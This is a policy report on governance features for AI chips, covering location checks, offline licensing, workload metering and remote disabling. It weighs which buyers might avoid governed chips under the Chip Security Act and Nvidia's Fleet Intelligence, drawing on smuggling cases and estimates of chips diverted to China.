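# Which buyers avoid AI chips with governance features, and what that leaves on the governed chips

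## Governance features on AI chips, and why it matters who avoids them

AI chips are the processors that companies use to train and run artificial-intelligence models. Most of the advanced ones come from the American company Nvidia, and since 2022 the United States has restricted their sale to China. Smugglers still get some into China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged this to a Senate committee on 3 December 2026, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

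A sales rule does little to control a chip once it leaves the factory, so lawmakers and chip makers have turned to controls that stay with the hardware. A governance feature is a function in a chip, its firmware (the low-level software built into the device) or its required software that lets someone other than the owner check or limit the chip's use. A chip is governed if it has an active governance feature and ungoverned otherwise.

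A customer who dislikes a governance feature may pick a different supplier, or rent computing power where the rule requiring it does not apply. If the customers who do this are mostly the ones with something to hide, governed chips will end up running harmless work, and the authority monitoring them will learn very little about the work it was worried about. How far that would happen depends on the feature, so this report describes the features first.

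### Four kinds of feature

Location verification checks whether a chip is where it is supposed to be, usually by timing its replies to servers at known places. It does not reveal what the chip is computing.

With offline licensing, a chip needs a signed, expiring licence to keep working at full capacity. It doesn't need a constant network connection, but somebody has to keep issuing the licences.

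Workload metering records how much computing a chip does, and possibly what kind, so the owner can report it or an inspector can check it. Unlike a location check, it collects information about the customer's work.

Remote disabling means stopping or slowing a chip from outside, by command or by withholding a licence. In political debate it is usually called a "kill switch". It overlaps with offline licensing, since the issuer can decline to renew a licence.

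People who argue about chip security often treat location checks, workload metering and off switches as one feature. A forecast that does this will go wrong early, because buyers may accept some of these features and reject others. A bank that doesn't mind a location check might refuse to have its workloads metered, while a foreign ministry might accept metering but refuse any chip that an American official could switch off.

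### The Chip Security Act

The main American proposal, the Chip Security Act, concerns the location of chips. Eight members of the House of Representatives, from both parties, introduced it on 15 May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Two months later, the White House's AI Action Plan called on the government to explore location verification for advanced chips, which Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* described as a boost for the bill. Senator Tom Cotton and fellow sponsors in the Senate have promoted it as a modern way to counter concealment, while conceding that no tool is foolproof.

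The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its central clauses, which would give the Secretary of Commerce a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on every covered chip that is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow "reliable verification" of whether the chip has been illegally diverted, as far as practicable and using techniques feasible at the time. This requirement does not cover chips that American buyers install in the United States.

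The bill defines a mechanism loosely, to include software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, as well as periodic on-site audits or inventories. As Rehman reads the bill, any one of about four options is enough, and the Commerce Department chooses which. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says the audit option protects customers who keep their machines offline.

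So the Act does not require a kill switch, and forecasters who model it as remote disabling are mistaken. Periodic chip counts by an auditor could satisfy the definition. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS, supports the same reading of the draft bill. According to the analysis, the draft avoided any language suggesting mandatory kill switches and prohibited features that could weaken cybersecurity or disable a chip's functions without due process. The draft also put off more invasive measures, such as slowing chips down or collecting telemetry (data that chips or servers send about their identity, location, condition or use), until after a feasibility study.

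Buyers, though, will run their chips for years, so they may consider future rules as well as the Act's current text. Reuters reported in May 2025 that Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the Act, wanted rules both to track chips and to stop improperly licensed ones from booting up. The Act covers only tracking, but Foster has since told MIT Technology Review that he intends to introduce a stricter bill in the new year that would require operators of advanced chips to have licences. A foreign customer could reasonably worry that licensing will follow tracking.

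As of 5 December 2026, the Act is close to becoming law. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move in July to add three export-control measures to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The last approval needed was from Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee. He backed the measures for the first time on 3 December, according to a Politico report quoted in *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). Faisal writes that House and Senate leaders had already agreed and expected to release the package within days.

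The Chip Security Act has an agreed place in a defence bill, but the bill's final text was still unpublished on 4 December. According to Faisal's summary, the Commerce Department would require "location tracking or inventory monitoring" for advanced chips shipped abroad, which fits the loose March definition. Only the final text will show whether the bar on disabling features survived the negotiations. The Act could also still be removed from the bill. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, lobbied to strip a similar chip measure from that year's defence package.

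### Whether tracking is feasible

The chip industry's public objection has been that the tracking may not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the Act and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible."

Foster gives a different account of Nvidia, which MIT Technology Review published on 12 November 2026 in *Nvidia privately confirmed it could track chips to fight smuggling*. According to a summary of the article in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Foster said that Nvidia's representatives "never put anything in writing", but that when the technical measures came up they reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this." Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment.

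This is one side's recollection of unrecorded conversations, from a man who wants the bill to pass. It would be thin evidence alone, but other sources support it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes Nvidia describing software-based location verification as "technically feasible to develop", and points to working prototypes on Nvidia's H100 chip. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* describes private demonstrations of optional Nvidia software that could indicate which country a chip was in. Stanciuc's (2026) *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said neoclouds outside the United States (newer cloud companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) must use its Fleet Intelligence software to prove where their chips are. That requirement is hard to reconcile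 with the claim that location verification is infeasible.

Trade associations want the technology validated "at a global deployment scale" before any mandate. The Action Fund replies, more convincingly, that nobody can validate it at that scale without deploying it. The industry's position still has some merit, because nearly all the evidence above is about locating the chips of customers who cooperate, which is easier than catching a smuggler who is trying to fool the check.

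A governance feature gives smugglers a reason to avoid a chip only if it works. If a check is easy to fool, they can stay and cheat, so the risky buyers remain on governed chips and the records about them are false. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, says of audits that people can move incriminating equipment before the inspector arrives unless inspections are random or at very short notice.

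### Adverse selection

The economist George Akerlof described the basic problem in his 1970 paper on used cars, *The Market for "Lemons"*. The seller knows whether a car is good but the buyer does not, so buyers offer what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars will not sell at that price. Once they withdraw, the average car on sale is worse, so buyers lower their offers and owners of merely decent cars withdraw too.

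Akerlof's own example, scaled into dollars, shows that this can stop all trade. Suppose owners value their cars at anything from $0 to $2,000, evenly spread, and a buyer values each car at 50% more than its owner does. If buyers could tell how good each car was, every car should sell. But if they can't, a price of $1,000 attracts only owners who value their cars at less than that. Those cars are worth an average of $500 to their owners and $750 to a buyer, who therefore won't pay $1,000. At a price of $750, the cars still for sale are worth an average of about $563 to a buyer. At any price *p*, the average is ¾*p*, so no cars are sold.

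Insurance markets can fail in a similar way. An insurer that cannot tell healthy customers from sick ones charges everyone the average cost. Healthy people find this a bad deal and leave, which raises the average cost of those who remain. The insurer then raises the premium, and more people leave.

Adverse selection occurs when the people a scheme most needs to include are the most likely to stay out of it. For a car market, these are the owners of good cars, and for an insurer, they are healthy people. For a chip regulator, they are customers with dangerous or forbidden projects, who know their own plans when the regulator does not.

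The analogy with insurance has limits. Insurers discover adverse selection quickly because claims rise and they lose money. When the riskiest buyers leave governed chips, a regulator sees clean records and fewer violations, just as it would if the rules were working. A customer's departure also doesn't in itself make a location check more annoying for the next customer, so there is no automatic spiral.

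The sorting does not have to run in the bad direction either. Amy Finkelstein and Kathleen McGarry found in 2006 that Americans who bought long-term care insurance were no more likely to enter a nursing home than those who did not. Some buyers expected to need care, but they were roughly offset by cautious people, who also bought insurance and turned out to need less care. Chip buyers could likewise have strong preferences for or against governance features for reasons that have little to do with the risk the buyers pose.

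### How many leave, and which ones

The number of buyers who leave chips with governance features does not show whether they are riskier than the buyers who stay. People debating these features often overlook this and treat a large exodus as proof that the risky buyers have escaped.

To illustrate the gap, suppose a market has a computing capacity of 100,000 H100-equivalents (the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply it), of which 5,000 do risky work. Coverage is the share of computing that runs on governed chips, measured either for all computing or for the risky part alone.

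| Who leaves | Capacity that leaves | Coverage of all computing power | Coverage of risky computing | Risky share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cross-section of buyers | 30,000 | 70% | 70% | 5% |
| Only risky buyers | 3,000 | 97% | 40% | 2% |
| Only harmless buyers | 30,000 | 70% | 100% | 7% |

An agency would happily announce 97% coverage, and yet that is the outcome in which it has lost sight of most of the risky work. When only harmless buyers go, the chip maker loses nearly a third of its market and the regulator loses nothing that it was looking for. (It may still regret the lost sales, for industrial or diplomatic reasons. That is a real cost and a different one.)

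### What a forecast needs

The assessor must estimate, for one proposed feature, how much computing power will leave governed chips and how much of the risky computing power will leave with it. The estimate requires five inputs: burden, buyers, alternatives, willingness to pay and risk.

The burden of a governance feature is the expense, delay, disclosure of information and exposure to somebody else's decisions that it imposes on a customer. Readers can't judge this burden from the name of a bill, because the same clause in the March text of the Chip Security Act could mean either an occasional visit from an auditor or a regular exchange of signals with a server.

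The same governance feature affects buyers differently. An evasion-minded buyer wants computing power for a use or place that the rules forbid. An averse lawful buyer has a permitted use but dislikes the feature because of concerns about privacy, sovereignty or reliability. The assessor needs to know roughly how much computing power each group buys, and how much goes to customers who are indifferent to the feature.

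Whether buyers who dislike a governance feature move away from governed chips depends on their alternatives. A buyer with no alternative must accept the feature or go without the chips, and if a smuggler goes without, the policy has worked. The law can also change which alternatives are available. For example, the AI Overwatch Act, one of the measures being considered alongside the Chip Security Act, is aimed partly at Chinese firms that use advanced chips remotely in overseas data centres.

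A buyer's willingness to pay to avoid is the most it would pay, above the price of a governed chip, for an otherwise identical ungoverned one. Later calculations of who stays on governed chips compare this with the ungoverned premium, the extra amount the market charges for ungoverned computing power of the same performance. A company that would pay up to $5,000 a chip to avoid a governance feature will stay if the premium is $8,000, even if it objects strongly to the feature.

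Risk is the harm a buyer's work could do. The assessor has to estimate it separately from the buyer's dislike of the feature, because a hospital guarding patient records and a laboratory hiding a weapons project might both pay $10,000 a chip to avoid a meter. If most buyers willing to pay that much resemble the hospital, their departure is mainly a commercial problem, but if enough of them are like the laboratory, the meter will miss much of what its designers built it to detect.

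## What location checks, licences and metering each cost a buyer

An assessor can estimate the burden of a governance feature by asking what information leaves the buyer's site, who can stop the chip, whether the feature works on an isolated network (one with no outside connection), how much harm a false alarm does, and how much the feature costs to run. The running cost is the easiest of these to measure and usually matters least.

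### Location checks

GPS can locate a device to within a few metres, but its signals may not reach inside a data centre and are easy to fake. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 survey of the options by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), instead favoured measuring how long messages take to travel over a network.

The check starts when a landmark, a server at a known place, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that never leaves the chip and sends the result back, while the landmark times the exchange. The signature shows which chip replied, and because the number is new each time, an old reply can't be reused.

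Signals travel about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. If the chip's reply comes back after 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is at most 1,000 km away. In general, the maximum distance in kilometres is 100 times the round-trip time in milliseconds.

That figure is only an upper limit on the chip's distance. The chip is normally closer, because congestion, indirect cable routes and the time it needs to sign all lengthen the round trip. A quick reply proves that the chip is nearby, but a slow one could come from a chip that is near or far.

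How much location checks burden an honest buyer depends partly on where the data centre is. If a chip replies to a landmark in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it must be inside a circle that contains no part of mainland China, so the buyer passes the check. Hanoi, however, is less than 200 km from the Chinese border, so a data centre there would need a nearby landmark and a reply in little more than a millisecond. Otherwise its owner would have to prove the chips' location some other way.

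IAPS put the precision of timing-based location checks at roughly 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the method. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts it at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which took the figure from a Tech Times report. A check that coarse cannot reliably tell neighbouring data centres apart, and no location check can show who is using a chip.

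The exchange reveals the chip's identity and rough location. As the Center for AI Safety Action Fund points out, it reveals nothing about the chip's work, because the reply is only a signature on a random number.

A location check alone cannot disable a chip. IAPS suggested pairing it with "region locking", which would disable a chip, or slow its links to other chips, if nobody could verify its location. A location check with region locking is a form of remote disabling, and the assessor should treat it as one.

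Timing checks do not work on an isolated network, because the chip has to exchange messages with the landmark. Such a site would need inspectors, or perhaps a check among the machines themselves. An interviewee in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* described machines that regularly confirm they can still reach one another. The seller learns that the machines are still together without learning exactly where they are, which the interviewee considered less intrusive.

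False alarms are likely to be an irritation for buyers. IAPS noted that changes to a data centre's connections, or to the wider internet, can make a chip look as if it has moved. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* suggests that regulators could treat a suspiciously wide range of possible locations as a sign of tampering, which is sensible but could flag an honest customer with a bad connection. A landmark that checks 10,000 chips every day makes 3.65 million checks a year, so even an error rate of one in a million produces three or four false alarms. One rerouted cable could also set off an alarm for every chip on the site at once. The owner then has to explain the alarm and perhaps host an inspector, but its chips keep running.

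### What CSET found about location checks

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, concluded that location verification would have a "feasible but non-trivial cost". Verification would help enforcement by generating leads and making smuggling more expensive. The report also found significant shortcomings that limit the value of verification, which it said had received too little attention.

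CSET judged each method of checking a chip's location on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that only physical inspections and timing checks passed. GPS, video inspections, mail-in inspections, inventory tools and methods that infer location from nearby networks all fell short on security. The March text of the Chip Security Act would still accept periodic inventories, which are probably the option that lawful buyers would mind least.

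The researchers compared the two methods that passed by simulating more than 10 million scenarios. Timing checks found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections in every scenario, though this result depends on the range of costs and detection rates used in the model. The researchers still want inspectors to follow up the leads.

CSET recommends that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, at first let companies choose their own method of checking location. BIS could then impose the best one after a testing period. CSET also recommends that a certified third party run the landmark servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. The choice of operator could matter more to a foreign buyer than the timing measurement itself, because the operator will hold an up-to-date list of where the buyer's chips are.

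Feldgoise told Tavenner that the added costs could deter some smuggling, but that exactly how much is "unknowable". Forecasters can still give a range, but it will have to be wide.

In 2024, IAPS estimated that a software-only scheme would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, but that estimate is now mostly outdated. Transformer reported a much higher IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total.

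Even the higher figure is too small to make a buyer change supplier. Spread over a million chips, it comes to between $2.50 and $12.50 per chip per year, for hardware that sells for tens of thousands of dollars. Investigating alarms will add to this cost. The chips may not need new parts. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that, according to Nvidia's documentation, the encryption key for location tracking is already embedded in the processors.

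### Offline licensing

In an offline licensing scheme, an issuer signs a short message that grants an allowance to one named chip. The chip can check the signature without contacting anybody. It loads the allowance into a protected counter, which counts down as the chip works. When the counter reaches zero, the chip stops or runs at reduced speed until somebody loads a new licence. The chip also records the licences it has used, so each one works only once.

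If each licence grants 2,160 hours, or 90 days of continuous work, the operator of 10,000 busy chips would need about 40,000 licences a year. Each licence is a tiny file, so an employee could carry a whole batch on a memory stick into a building with no internet connection. Licensing therefore suits isolated sites, where a timing check doesn't work at all.

If a licence covers a set number of running hours or operations, each renewal shows the issuer how heavily the buyer has used the chip. A customer who renews a 2,160-hour licence after 90 days has run the chip continuously, while one who renews after a year has left it idle about three-quarters of the time. A licence with a fixed expiry date reveals less, but the chip then needs a clock that its owner cannot reset.

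The issuer can stop a chip by not renewing its licence, but the chip can keep running until the current licence runs out. With 90-day licences and renewal dates spread evenly, a refusal would take 45 days on average to stop a chip in constant use. Seven-day licences would cut that to three or four days. Licence length is therefore one of the first things to look for in a proposal, because a shorter licence gives the issuer faster control and leaves the buyer less time to sort out a mistake.

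Mistakes with licences cost a buyer much more than mistakes with location checks. Operators of big clusters already cope with single chips failing, so one lost licence would hardly matter. But if the issuer's system breaks down, or an official wrongly puts a hold on a customer's account, all the customer's licences could expire at once. If each of 10,000 chips earns $2 an hour, one idle day costs $480,000. Governments that fear a deliberate cut-off are worried about something worse than such an accident.

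Running costs are a guess because licensing for this purpose is still at the design stage. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, presented it as an option if the risks from AI come to justify it, or for less trusted buyers. The components they discuss include secure memory, clocks, tamper-proofing and counters that cannot run backwards. Signing 40,000 small files a year costs little, but it is harder to build a chip whose counter a well-funded owner can't tamper with, and O'Gara and colleagues list tamper resistance among the open problems.

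### Workload metering

The simplest meter counts hours of use or arithmetic operations. O'Gara and colleagues discuss more ambitious reports, which could cover the data and training techniques a developer used, or where it deployed a model.

A regulator may learn little from a simple count of a chip's operations. O'Gara and colleagues cite an American executive order, since revoked, that required developers to report any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. An H100 running efficiently performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 10,000 of them would take about 290 days to reach that threshold, and the counter on each chip would then read about 10²². The counters would read the same if 10,000 unrelated customers each rented one chip for 290 days.

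To tell these cases apart, the meter also has to record which chips were working together. O'Gara and colleagues propose encrypted links between chips that would help verify how a cluster is connected and could also limit the number of chips in it. A proposal that starts as a harmless usage meter therefore tends to grow, and the assessor should ask whether the proposed version could do what its sponsors describe. If it couldn't, buyers may expect a more intrusive version later.

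The metering count can be kept in protected memory on the chip, which the owner cannot rewrite, or in an ordinary software log on the server. The owner might read it and send a signed total once a year, an inspector might read it on a visit, or the chip maker might receive it continuously. A hospital might accept the annual total but refuse the continuous stream. Some designs aim to confirm a fact about a workload without exposing the workload itself, which would make closer monitoring easier for such a buyer to accept.

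A meter can work on an isolated network if someone collects the readings by hand, but it can stop a chip only if a licence or some other control depends on the meter.

If metering leads to a false suspicion that a company ran a forbidden workload, the company may have to reveal what it actually ran, which could be what it wanted to keep private. A company wrongly suspected of moving its chips can just show them to an inspector. O'Gara and colleagues warn that mechanisms must prevent leaks of sensitive intellectual property, and they leave the running cost as an open question. An existing Nvidia product gives some idea of the running cost of metering in ordinary software.

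### Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025 Nvidia announced an optional monitoring service, now called Fleet Intelligence, for data-centre operators. The company stressed that customers would install the software themselves and that its GPUs (the type of AI chip it sells) contain no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors.

The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. According to Nvidia (2026), the agent reads each GPU's power draw, temperature, clock speed, memory and utilisation, along with the server's processor, disk and network use. The agent sends these readings to a portal that Nvidia runs. It cannot change any settings, and Nvidia has released the source code so that customers can see what it collects.

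The service also checks whether each chip is genuine. The GPU signs measurements of its own configuration, and an Nvidia server compares them with the expected values, daily or on demand. This check works only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Chips from the older Hopper generation, such as the H100, can be monitored but not checked this way.

How the service establishes location is less clear. NVIDIA's *Usage*, a manual for the agent, describes a "compute zone" setting, but this is an optional label that the operator types in, so it does not prove where a chip is. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reported that the software can estimate a chip's location by timing messages between the customer's systems and Nvidia's servers, the method IAPS and CSET favour.

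Nvidia charges nothing for Fleet Intelligence. According to the manual, its agent should use less than 1% of the server's processor and under 500 megabytes of memory. On an isolated network, the agent can write its readings to local files. Tom's Hardware pointed out that Nvidia could not use the service to switch off GPUs, even if it revealed that they had been smuggled into China.

The debate about Fleet Intelligence is mostly about location, but its standard agent also does some workload metering, and the burden on the buyer is the data this reveals. NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* describes how to call up detailed telemetry for a single machine over a chosen period. Anyone with these records for a whole site could see, for example, that several thousand GPUs had run at full load for six weeks and then gone idle at the same time, which would look a lot like a training run. The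 records would not show the model or its data, but they would still interest a competitor.

A regulator might not see any of this. The software can produce a signed inventory report that an outsider can check with a public key, so an operator could give BIS a list of chips and keep the usage records to itself. Nvidia would still receive whatever telemetry the agent sends. If the operator is a neocloud, much of that telemetry describes work by its tenants, who may never have agreed to the arrangement.

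Fleet Intelligence went from an opt-in service to a condition of doing business in less than a year. On 6 November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported, citing Bloomberg, that computing providers in the region had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia partners. The requirement for all neoclouds outside the United States followed on 30 November, and Nvidia tied it to BIS audits. Buyers who suspect that today's mild requirement will get stricter can cite this example.

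Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia did not give a start date, name the chip models covered, or say what happens to an operator that refuses. The manual includes a command that disconnects a server from the service, after which the server sends nothing more. That is reasonable for a voluntary tool, but under a mandate, an operator's willingness to comply will depend on what Nvidia does when a server stops reporting.

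Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. This doesn't show that buyers in general accept telemetry. Most of those operators presumably signed up while the service was optional because they wanted its fault alerts and dashboards, so they are probably the customers least likely to object. The operators that refuse or quietly buy elsewhere after the mandate will be far better evidence of how much buyers object.

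Some buyers will welcome a governance feature if it gets them chips they couldn't otherwise have. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, interviewed Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with customers in Malaysia. BIS had just begun to require licences for exports of advanced chips to Malaysia and four other countries, and Rudometkin complained that the rules put honest, already vetted customers through another time-consuming layer of compliance. He didn't object to Fleet Intelligence, and said that if promising to install it would help win approval, "then, by all means, we're going to do it."

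He is one reseller, speaking on the day of the announcement about his supplier's product, but his reasoning is sound. The assessor should subtract the feature's benefits to the buyer from its burdens. A location check could leave a customer in Malaysia better off overall if it gets them chips months sooner. Smugglers cannot get that benefit, so a feature that comes with faster approval would keep lawful buyers on governed chips without doing much to attract smugglers.

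### Expected aversion by type of buyer

The table below shows how strongly four types of buyer are likely to object to each feature, before counting any such benefit. A confidentiality buyer is a lawful customer with private work to protect, and a sovereignty buyer dislikes depending on a foreign power. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most advanced models.

Only two of the twelve grades have any evidence behind them, and in both cases it is weak. The grade for confidentiality buyers and location checks draws on enrolment in Fleet Intelligence, which has the bias already described. The grade for sovereignty buyers and licences draws on Nvidia's public denial that its chips contain kill switches, since a company rarely issues such a denial unless it thinks customers are worried. The other ten are inferred from how the features work, so an assessor should be quick to change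 them when real buyers start making choices.

| Buyer | Location check | Offline licence | Workload metering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion-minded | Very high if the chip is in a forbidden country, because a truthful reply gives it away. Low if only the use is forbidden. (Reasoning) | High. The chip stops without renewals, and each renewal gives the issuer a chance to ask questions. (Reasoning) | Very high if the use is forbidden. Moderate for a smuggler whose work is ordinary. (Reasoning) |
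| Confidentiality | Low. The reply contains nothing about the work. (Weak evidence) | Low with a fixed expiry date. Moderate if renewals show how heavily the buyer uses its chips. (Reasoning) | High. Usage records can reveal the size and timing of a project. (Reasoning) |
| Sovereignty | Moderate. A foreign body would hold a current map of the country's AI chips. (Reasoning) | Very high. A foreign issuer could let the chips run down. (Weak evidence) | High. A foreign reader could follow the government's workloads. (Reasoning) |
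| Frontier developer | Low. Sites with 100,000 chips are hard to hide anyway. (Reasoning) | High. One late batch of licences could halt a very expensive training run. (Reasoning) | Moderate for a simple total. High if the meter also records training methods. (Reasoning) |

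## Buyers who want to evade controls

Buyers who want to evade controls have different things to hide. The rules bar some buyers from owning the chips at all, because of where those buyers are or who controls them. Others own their chips legally but use them for work the rules forbid. Middlemen buy chips to resell, and many care little about what the final customer does.

### What each buyer stands to lose

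A location check may have little effect on a company running smuggled chips in mainland China. Selling restricted chips is not illegal there, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), and American investigators can do little inside the country. The company can keep using the chips unless the feature can also slow or stop them.

The middleman who supplied the chips is in more danger than the Chinese buyer, because he may go to prison. Grunewald and Fist argued in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that location verification would reveal which chips had been smuggled and which exporters were responsible. A location check therefore hurts the buyer mainly by making middlemen scarcer or more expensive. The assessor should estimate that effect as well as how much the buyer dislikes the check.

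Workload metering hardly matters to a middleman while he holds the chip, since he probably isn't running it. But any feature that stays active after the sale could lower the price his customer will pay, and a licence that someone must keep renewing could lower it a lot.

A buyer barred by nationality or ownership may keep its chips in a country where other companies can have them legally, so the chips will pass a location check. A licence issuer that asks who really controls the company is more likely to catch this buyer.

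A buyer hiding a forbidden use at an approved site might welcome a location check, since a clean record makes the site look compliant. Such a buyer has more to fear from metering, or from a licence whose issuer asks about the work. Any figure for how common these buyers are is a guess, because public cases provide almost no evidence. The five American prosecutions in EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) all concern where chips went.

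### The Supermicro case

In March 2026 U.S. prosecutors charged three men linked to the American server maker Supermicro with conspiring to divert its servers to China. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, an unnamed Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million of them went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. The main conspiracy charge carries up to 20 years in prison.

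The intermediary could pass for an ordinary large customer. The indictment ranks it 11th among Supermicro's customers in fiscal 2024, with $99.7 million in revenue (Fortune, 2026).

Prosecutors also allege that the group staged thousands of non-working replica servers for inspections. This is a problem for the audit option in the Chip Security Act, because an inspector who only counts servers can get the expected number even when the chips are gone. A replica could not have passed a timing check, and an inspector who asked each machine for a signed reply should also have spotted the fakes.

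One of the three, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Supermicro's co-founder, Wally Liaw, has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. The third man, Steven Chang, is still at large. Supermicro itself is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme. The guilty plea makes it hard to doubt that a scheme existed, but the case against Liaw and the total that reached China are still unproven.

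### The Megaspeed case

The evidence against Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, is weaker. Bloomberg found, in reporting quoted by Epoch, that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, and nobody has publicly accounted for the other 50,000.

American officials said on 16 November 2026 that they had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June 2025, and the Justice Department later took charge of a criminal investigation. On 25 November 2026 the Commerce Department was due to add Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, a list of organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. The rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion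 but does not say that any took place, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) noted.

Megaspeed says its business is lawful. It has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive, Alice Huang, had committed offences over suspected false declarations, but warned her for playing down her role in the company. They are still investigating the company and six other people.

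Location verification suits a dispute like this well, because the main question is whether 50,000 particular chips are where their owner says they are.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had moved AI chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is roughly a third of China's AI computing power and about 3% of the world's. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese firms rent in other countries.

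Epoch reached this figure in two ways, reasoning that every smuggled chip must both leave the legitimate supply chain and find a buyer in China. The diversion method starts with alleged cases from indictments and journalism, which total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch then adjusts this total down for false reports and chips that never arrived, and up for undetected smuggling. The result is about 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

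The upward adjustment is the least reliable step. Epoch assumes that about 25% of diversion has been detected, a figure influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its 90% range for that share is 10–80% in the main text but 10–60% in a footnote.

A simplified version of Epoch's calculation shows how much the estimate depends on the assumed detection rate. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases make up about 90% of the listed computing power. Epoch assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers went to China, and between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips. Taking the midpoints and adding the smaller cases gives about 190,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch also assumes that reporting is about 80% accurate, which lowers the total to about 150,000. Dividing by a 25% detection rate gives about 610,000. An 80% detection rate would give 190,000, and a 10% rate would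 give 1.5 million.

The result also depends heavily on a single company, Megaspeed. At a 25% detection rate, the same calculation gives about 430,000 if none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China and 780,000 if all of them did. Anyone using Epoch's estimate should revise it when the investigation ends.

The resale method multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Epoch assumes 38 to 150 dealers for 2024 and 20 to 200 for 2025. In its model, most dealers sell between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. Epoch assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such dealers and scales the total up to include the rest. This gives about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch's final figure combines the resale and diversion estimates, with more weight on diversion.

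Two earlier estimates were lower. Grunewald and Fist, writing for the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a publication about China and technology, built on their work to estimate smuggling in 2025. The table uses Epoch's versions of all the figures, with 90% intervals in brackets.

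| | CNAS for 2024, ChinaTalk for 2025 | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| H100-equivalents, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| H100-equivalents, 2025 | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
| H100-equivalents, both years | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

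The estimates differ more on computing power than on the number of chips, because Epoch assumes that smugglers moved a larger share of newer, faster models. All the intervals overlap, but this confirms less than it would if the estimates were independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch borrowed much of its resale method from CNAS.

These figures show that barred buyers want a lot of chips and that middlemen can supply them, but not how many of those buyers a new feature would deter. A rule that applies only to new exports wouldn't cover the chips already in China.

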